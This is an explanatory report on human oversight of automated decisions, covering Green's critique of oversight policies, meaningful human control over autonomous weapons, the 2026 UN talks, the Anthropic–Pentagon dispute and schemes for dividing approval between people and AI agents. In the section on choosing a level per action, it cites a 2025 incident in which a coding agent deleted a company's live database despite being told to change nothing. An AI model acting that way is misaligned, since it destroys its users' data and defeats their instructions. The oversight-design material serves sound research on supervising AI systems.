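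The case against delay is that people are still hired, refused and investigated in the meantime. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a month, and overseers who met the Act's requirements would catch half of these errors. A 16-month delay would then result in 8,000 wrongful rejections that overseers would have caught. If they would catch only one error in ten, the number falls to 1,600. The delay also lets more systems reach the market in time for the exemption. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies during the delay, because the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, but it protects only people subject to solely automated decisions.

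### Green's criticism

The harm from the delay depends on whether human oversight works. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that it does. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

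1. All these policies assume that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they cannot.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe, and governments adopt them without dealing with their basic problems.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to be in charge.

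Experiments with radiologists, recruiters and programmers considerably support the second step. Working conditions make the problem worse because overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule, as Green told the Financial Times (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the third step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, at sentencing. The supplier kept its method secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge could check how the score weighed the facts. The court accepted the score partly because judges remained free to disregard it, and it required written warnings about the score's limits. But a judge who doesn't know how the supplier calculated a score has little basis for deciding when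 to disregard it.

Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to flag benefit fraud and promises that examiners will check every flag. Under Green's proposal, it would first have to test the examiners, perhaps by planting 200 false flags among 2,000 real cases. If they caught only 60, the agency could not present them as an adequate safeguard. It could give them more time or better evidence and test them again, improve the software until it was safe without them, or drop the plan. The agency would bear the burden of proof before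 it made any decisions, whereas in Michigan and Australia claimants bore it afterwards.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is already a partial version of this. It requires departments to complete an impact assessment before they put a system into use, and to publish the results. In the wording Green examined, a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels, so the directive still relies on an individual official where the stakes are highest. It also doesn't require the public approval that Green proposes.

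### Replies to Green

One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's second step suggests. People did help in some experiments, including the one on default judgments. Oversight seems to work better when the overseer forms an opinion first or has information that the software lacks. These findings are a reason to require such conditions by law, which fits Green's own demand for evidence. They also weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee software effectively.

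Human oversight may also be worth having even when it catches few errors, because some people affected by a decision value being heard by a person. Green's fourth step is a good answer to this argument where the official lacks real power, since the person affected can then blame the official, who could not have decided otherwise.

Defenders of the AI Act can add that it also sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality and accuracy. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite these requirements. If the requirements work, a provider cannot excuse a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it. The objection about false legitimacy is stronger against the Wisconsin ruling, or Michigan's later rule that a person must verify each fraud finding, because neither requires the system itself to work well.

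Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. Officials who want a system will write its justification, and reviewers with hundreds of documents to approve may become as inattentive as examiners with hundreds of cases. Robodebt continued for years after its faults were public, so institutional scrutiny can fail too. The process would also be slow, and a small council might reasonably give up on a helpful program because it could not afford the tests. Governments could limit this burden by reserving the full procedure for decisions that seriously affect people, as Canada does with its impact levels.

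Even a well-tested and publicly approved system will get some cases wrong. A claimant whose wages have been attributed to the wrong person needs someone who will look at her payslips and has the power to cancel the debt, even if the agency's software makes fewer mistakes than its clerks did. Green's proposal would make her less likely to need that person, and a right like the one in Article 22 gives her a way to reach them.

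## Meaningful human control over weapons and other systems

A person can review and cancel a debt that a claimant was wrongly billed for, but review can't help someone a weapon has already killed. The debate about autonomous weapons is therefore largely about the control people need before a strike. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers often call this "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands what the system does, can influence it and can answer for it.

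### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013, a British minister assured Parliament that the country's weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, responded the next month with *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It asked the government to explain what it counted as control, and to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. (The group takes its name from a treaty article that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.)

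In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes base the case for meaningful human control on two premises that they expect most people to accept. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. "Meaningful" stands for whatever control requires beyond pressing the button. Roff and Moyes suggest predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, and someone who is accountable.

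In November 2012, five months before the phrase appeared, the US Department of Defense adopted a different formula. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes this definition, which covers weapons that a person supervises and can override (a human on the loop) as well as those with a human out of the loop.

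Article 36 focuses on whether a person controls each attack, while the directive focuses on whether the weapon's design leaves room for judgement, which a commander may exercise hours earlier when choosing where to send it. The directive bans no type of weapon, and the department itself decides what is appropriate after testing, a legal review and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains the American view that the right level of human input varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. For example, a defence against drones under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

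Other governments have mixed the two vocabularies. The Cove, an Australian army website, compares several of their wordings. British defence rules from 2024 refer to "appropriate human oversight", while in its broader doctrine Britain promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states jointly advocated "meaningful human control". A government can thus adopt the word "meaningful" and still let context determine nearly everything, so the wording alone is weak evidence of how its forces use weapons.

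### Approval without control, and control without approval

People who approve a strike may lack the information to tell a right target from a wrong one, the time to use it, or any real freedom to refuse. According to another post on the military law blog Articles of War, a human approval shows that someone authorised an action, but not that the commander understood the recommendation.

The best-known example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to accounts that Articles of War cites, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and the system misidentified about 10 percent of targets. Israel's military says analysts examine each target independently, and outsiders cannot easily verify either account. If the figures are right, officers had little control over most strikes even though they authorised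 each one.

People can have considerable control over a weapon without approving each shot. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a warship's missile defence. The crew supervise the system but do not approve individual shots, because incoming missiles arrive too fast. Gisel considers the risks relatively limited, since the system works on the high seas against missiles with recognisable signatures. The crew can decide beforehand what it may shoot at, where, and for how long.

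Such limits give commanders control because they reduce the number of situations in which the weapon can go wrong. Suppose a loitering munition attacks anything that emits a certain radar signal, and that one civilian object it would mistake for a target appears per 100 square kilometres per hour. If its commander lets it search 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter an average of 0.05 such objects, or one in every 20 missions. If the commander lets it search 400 square kilometres for six hours, it will encounter an average of 24. The weapon is equally autonomous in both cases, but the first commander can predict much better what it will hit.

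Limits set in advance work less well when the situation can change. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and the laws of war then forbid the attack. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology cannot read such signals from the context as a person can. A shorter time limit makes such mistakes rarer but does not help the weapon recognise a surrender.

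### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which offers a theory of why a person can approve an action without controlling it. The theory builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would have braked for a child in the road had this kind of control even if no child appeared.

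Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a system of people, machines and organisations, and propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

1. Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If there is a good reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire.
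2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each action or be nearby. The officer with 20 seconds per target does not help the system satisfy tracking, because the system would strike nearly the same people without the officer. The warship's defence can satisfy tracking if it reliably distinguishes missiles from other objects, and it can satisfy tracing if its crew know its limits and accept responsibility for switching it on.

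A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. An army engineer may know exactly what a landmine does and accept responsibility for laying it, which satisfies tracing. But the mine explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, so it fails tracking. A very good defence system may satisfy tracking for now even if its crew never learned how it works and could not answer for what it does. Tracing would then depend on whether someone else, such as the designer or the admiral who deployed it, understands the system and accepts that responsibility.

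### The Tempe crash

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their theory for civilian systems too. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test case because investigators documented the crash in detail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, from November 2019, the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then about 100 metres away, several times the distance the car needed to stop.

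The car failed the tracking condition. A person crossing the road is an obvious reason to slow down, but the software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. It classified Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was moving into the car's path. When it detected the danger, it waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from triggering the brakes. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

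The car was responding to Uber's reasons, since the company had good grounds for not wanting it to brake for every plastic bag. Tracking failed because the reason that mattered more, Herzberg's safety, had too little effect on what the car did. Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for this. Investigators found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash.

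Tracing is harder to judge. Uber's engineers knew about the delay and the limits on braking, while the driver was in the best position to know that people would hold the driver responsible for a crash. The theory requires at least one person with both kinds of understanding, and some managers could have had both. They knew that the car depended on its driver, yet Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and did little to check whether drivers were watching the road. If it is enough to be in a position to understand, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording allows, then Uber's managers satisfied the tracing condition and should have answered for the crash.

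The legal consequences fell mainly on the driver. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its maker.

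Elish's idea fits the Tempe crash only in part. The driver had real power to prevent the crash but gave it up by looking away. The Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. As the experiments on complacency suggest, a company that asks one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours can expect lapses. Uber had far more control than the driver over how many lapses would occur, although the driver had more control over this one.

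### Making the conditions testable

An engineer cannot directly test whether a system "responds to the relevant moral reasons". *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2020) takes a first step towards such a test by ordering reasons by how closely they are connected to the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to turn left is close to the car's movement, the plan to get home is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. Testers can then change one reason at a time and see whether the behaviour changes with it. A car that obeys every turn of the wheel by a drunk driver tracks the driver's immediate intentions, but not the plan to get home or society's interest in safe roads.

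*Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, a 2022 paper by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, turns the theory into four properties a system should have. The right-hand column of the table shows how an army might test a radar-seeking munition for each property.

| Property | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The designers specify the situations in which the system may act, including the moral limits | Place target radars outside the permitted area and on a mock hospital, and check that the weapon holds fire |
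| People and the system have accurate and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other | Have operators predict what the weapon will do in 100 simulated missions, and count the wrong predictions |
| Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Check whether the operator who would take the blame could have stopped the attack in the time available |
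| Clear links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility | Pick a past strike and see whether investigators can find who set each limit, and whether those people knew what they were responsible for |

The third test would detect a moral crumple zone before anyone died. If trained operators stop only 10 percent of faulty attacks in a simulator, the army should not hold them responsible for the other 90 percent. Passing all four tests would still leave some doubt, because an enemy will deliberately create situations the testers did not think of.

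One objection to the theory is that it doesn't determine whose reasons count. A weapon that faithfully followed the wishes of a commander who wanted a massacre would respond very well to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that only the relevant moral reasons count, but then a tester needs a moral view, or at least a set of laws, before starting the test. For weapons, the laws of war supply much of what the tester needs. They require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions.

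The theory may also permit too much. If a machine ever responded to the reasons for holding fire better than soldiers do, and a general understood the machine and took responsibility for it, the theory would let the machine choose whom to kill. The ICRC objects to such weapons on ethical grounds that do not depend on their accuracy. In Gisel's words, they "reduce human beings to data". Anyone who agrees needs a separate rule against letting machines target people.

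In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper for a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned that many older weapons with no autonomy would fail a strict standard of control. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often had little idea where their bombs would land. It is unclear why a machine should have to meet a higher standard. One answer is that the bombing of cities in that war is a poor benchmark, and states have since tightened the law. Another is that autonomy introduces a new kind of error, because an autonomous weapon can select the wrong target and hit it precisely, rather than just miss the target a person chose.

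### The case for a treaty and the case against

Campaigners want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to act before such weapons become entrenched in military practice. Part of the campaigners' case is that it may be unclear who has broken the law when a weapon does something nobody intended, because the laws of war place duties on states and people, not machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability requires meaningful human control, and that users must understand how a weapon functions to have that control, a requirement close to the tracing condition.

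The ICRC wants bans on two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. In its working paper for the August talks, the ICRC (2026) also asks states to restrict the remaining weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only because of how someone is using it. This restriction would help with tracking, since software can recognise the shape of a tank much more easily than it can judge what people are doing in a house. But it would not be enough by itself. Gisel warns that a munition that targets radars may destroy one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

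The United States opposes binding rules. According to Articles of War, American diplomats regularly argue that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters most, that fixed standards of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon stay responsible for it however autonomous it is. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

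Preferring "judgement" makes some sense. A soldier who fires an ordinary missile cannot call it back, but may have thought hard about whether to fire. A drone pilot can control every movement of the aircraft and still choose the wrong target. But "good faith" in the American formula describes the commander's state of mind, so a commander who sincerely trusts a weapon that nobody has tested properly could satisfy the formula without satisfying the tracking condition.

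Russia agrees that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The delegate called human control an important means of complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which would make a duty to maintain such control hard for anyone else to enforce.

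The military case for autonomy rests partly on speed. Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 25 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second, which will arrive in about 31 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot has time to approve shots at only three. As with the fastest cyberattacks, requiring approval would make the defence too slow to work. The argument is less persuasive for a weapon that attacks a parked radar or a person in a building, since the attacker usually chooses when to strike and can take longer to decide.

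Counterfire, in which an army shoots back at artillery that has just fired and may soon move, falls between these cases. In *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (Strauss Center, 2026), Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI can shorten the time between detecting enemy guns and firing at them without changing what the law requires. Ezekannagha adds that AI can improve compliance, because better checks on the target reduce uncertainty.

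This second claim is the argument from precision, and it supports better sensors and software more directly than it supports autonomy. An officer can use the same improved identification and still make the decision. Removing the officer saves lives only if the officer would respond too late or make the decisions worse. Both are possible, and people who assist a more accurate machine often lower its accuracy. But armies publish little about how accurate their weapons are in combat, and good results on a test range may not carry over to war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons which use AI for targeting are unreliable in unfamiliar environments and may cause conflicts to escalate unexpectedly.

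The argument that enemies would ignore the rules depends on whether compliance with a treaty could be verified. If each side could verify that the other complied, both would lose the same capability and neither would be at a disadvantage. Verification would be difficult, because a drone that waits for a pilot's command may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may turn one into the other. Rules on conduct would be somewhat easier to enforce after the fact if armies had to record who set each weapon's limits.

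### The UN talks in 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, and it has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft, by consensus, "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

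Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. This covers any system with that capability, whatever its designers intended. The chair explained, in a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations, that a system that picks its own targets from a category is included. An example would be a drone that attacks any tank it finds in an area. A drone sent against a particular formation that officers have identified themselves is apparently not included.

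In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The final wording requires only that the components operate together, so a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because its data could help select a target. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doubts that the experts intended this.

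The report makes human judgement and control a requirement for complying with the law and describes how people exercise them. Italy's delegate noted that they may do so "directly or indirectly". Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander who sets tight limits on target, area and time may exercise enough control. The American delegate, whose government had refused the term "human control" in March, praised the text for explaining the need for "control and human judgment". The word "human" in that phrase strictly applies only to judgement, which may be an accident of drafting or may be how the experts reached agreement.

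Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists late cuts to the text, made partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. The final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the laws of war, whereas a wider draft had covered all international law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had removed an earlier paragraph the day before adoption because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

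Some of these cuts affect the conditions for meaningful control. A complex weapon's designers are often the people who understand it best, so a text that does not mention design gives states less help in finding someone who can answer for what the weapon does. But according to the chair, the text still requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. That requirement preserves part of the tracing condition, if states take it seriously.

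The characterisation also leaves out much of the military AI already in use. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the draft wording would not cover AI systems that help people choose targets. Lavender was such a system. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the agenda "very narrow" for this reason, and notes that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. If a rule applies only when no person intervenes, an army can easily avoid it by having someone approve each target after a glance.

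Support for binding rules grew through the autumn, although the counts measure different commitments. By early September, 76 states wanted to begin negotiating a binding instrument. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' count in Anews, more than 95 states expressed support for a treaty at the convention's review conference in November.

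The review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and WGCU reported that Washington wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block the majority.

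The compromise gives the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the compromise as a missed opportunity.

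Both reactions are reasonable. The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, so the experts now have a more definite task. But the states that oppose a treaty can still block one in 2028, and armies will have had two more years to build the weapons they prefer. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly. States did something similar with landmines when they negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. The United States never ratified that treaty, yet WGCU notes that the country stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles over time. A treaty without the main military powers might influence them in the same way, though it might have little effect on weapons they consider more useful than mines. India and South Africa also warned in September against splitting the rules between several forums.

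### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict what an army does with autonomous systems. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, to bar the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, officials had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

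Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company considers current models too unreliable to make lethal decisions safely by themselves. The department answered that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. The department has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. A commander also has less control over a system that may refuse an order for reasons its maker chose. Yet the maker probably knows best where the model fails, and ignoring this knowledge makes it harder for an army to satisfy the tracing condition.

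The dispute is narrower than it appears, because the department's own directive already requires human judgement over the use of force. Articles of War notes that the department's later agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, refers to existing policy requirements for human control. But Anthropic sought a limit that the government could not remove by itself. The department can revise its own policy, while it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract.

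The company challenged the designation in two courts because the government had based it on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked it in March and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". At the time, the Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

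An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September the court ruled two to one that the department could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

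The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not yet announced a decision.

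## Ways to divide decisions between people and machines

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may set limits on an AI system. Whoever sets them also has to decide which actions the system may take alone, which a person must approve, and how to keep that person alert. Researchers have proposed several arrangements but have tested few of them on people. Most of the arrangements protect the person who uses or supervises the system and do less for the people its decisions affect.

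### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps someone research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports | Control everything |
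| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or refuse |
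| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the activity log, or switch the agent off |

Level 4 puts a human in the loop only for the actions that need approval. At level 5, a human is on the loop only if they watch the log closely enough to use the off-switch in time.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent can stop for approval before every action, and a weak one can run by itself if the task is simple enough. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent can use. An agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised without doing much harm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates autonomy from permission, so an agent might be permitted to take part in payments but only to prepare them for approval.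 Taking a tool away from an agent limits it without using anyone's attention, unlike requiring a person to approve its actions.

A low level doesn't guarantee that the user is really in control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several rival scales, warns that people may rely too much even on agents with little autonomy. The scale also leaves out decision subjects. A recruitment agent at level 2 works closely with the recruiter, but the applicants have no more say than they would at level 5. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so the "approver" might not be a person.

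One proposal is for an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit organisation, to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then add more and more human involvement until it succeeded at a set share of tasks. However, this test partly measures ability. An unreliable agent that never asks for help would fail the first run and miss the top level, even though it acts alone in practice. A certifier should therefore also count how often the agent acts without asking.

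*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to help organisations sort the agents they build by risk. But Feng and colleagues report no experiment on whether users at one level catch more mistakes than users at another.

### Choosing a level for each action

One agent may take both harmless and dangerous actions, so any single level of autonomy will be too strict for some or too lax for others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets a limit for each kind of action based on how bad a mistake would be, whether it can be undone, how much time there is to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could influence the system's inputs. The rules, slightly simplified, are as follows.

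- The machine may act with nobody watching if mistakes are minor, software undoes them quickly, an independent check exists and adversaries have little influence.
- If a person would be too slow, the machine may act within limits that someone set beforehand, provided the action is reversible or independently checked. A person can stop it and reviews a sample of its actions afterwards.
- If a mistake would be serious or irreversible and there is time for a proper review, a person approves each action.
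- If a mistake would be serious and no independent check exists, the machine only gives advice.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the criteria, and cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. The supplier then separated test data from live data and made it easier to restore earlier versions, which protects users even when an agent ignores its instructions.

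Suppose a small firm has an agent that may draft letters to suppliers and file their invoices, but must ask the owner before it pays.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Independent check | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, since nobody outside has seen it | The owner reads it before sending | The agent acts alone |
| File an invoice | Yes, since the firm keeps earlier versions | Software compares the invoice with the order | The agent acts alone, and the owner checks ten a month |
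| Pay an invoice | Often not, once the money has left | The order confirms the price, but not that the goods arrived | The agent asks first |

Waiting for the owner to approve each payment is a minor problem here because most invoices are not due for weeks. The number of requests is a bigger problem. If the firm receives 200 invoices a month and the owner has two hours to review payments, each one gets 36 seconds. The owner could instead let the agent pay bills under $100 from known suppliers without asking, up to a total of $3,000 a month. If that covers 150 of the invoices, the other 50 get almost two and a half minutes each, and the cap limits the loss from mistaken small payments.

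The rule covers wrong payments but not missing ones. If the agent files a genuine invoice as a duplicate, it never requests payment, and the supplier goes unpaid. The owner's monthly sample therefore has to include invoices that never led to a payment request.

A check may also be less independent than it seems. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose the agent misreads 2 percent of invoices, and the checking software misses 10 percent of errors that testers planted but 30 percent of the agent's own. The ratio is 3, and 0.6 percent of invoices end up with an uncaught error, rather than the 0.2 percent that the test with planted errors would suggest. In an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus that Ghanem cites, 48 programs that AI coding agents had written to the same specification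 often failed on the same inputs. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so a check can be well worth having without being fully independent.

Ghanem's rules leave the organisation to decide what counts as "serious" or "minor", and Ghanem did not test them in an experiment. The organisation also needs a way to settle conflicts between speed and control. *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology (Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues, 2025), describes four ways to do this. Designers can put both values on one scale and maximise the total, set a minimum for each, redefine a value, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. An organisation takes the first approach when it weighs the cost of a review against the errors the review prevents. The firm's owner might prefer the second and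 require at least two minutes of review for every payment over $1,000, however much time that takes in total.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

If a person's attention is limited, a system can ask for their approval too often. Suppose an overloaded reviewer receives 100 requests, ten of them dangerous, and catches only four of the dangerous ones. If a filter passes on just 30 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer may have time to catch 80 percent of those eight. They would then stop about six, even though they never see the other two. At that rate, the filter helps as long as it passes on more than five of the ten dangerous requests.

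In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this trade-off. Turan judged that 83 of 125 possible actions by a coding agent needed approval or should be blocked. Software scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching a set number of reviews. Each further review then lowered the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

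| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer who tires after 25 reviews is sent every request, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through, compared with about 35 when the reviewer is sent 64 percent of requests. The improvement comes from leaving out requests that are mostly safe. Dropping requests at random would let more dangerous actions through, because even the tired reviewer catches one in five.

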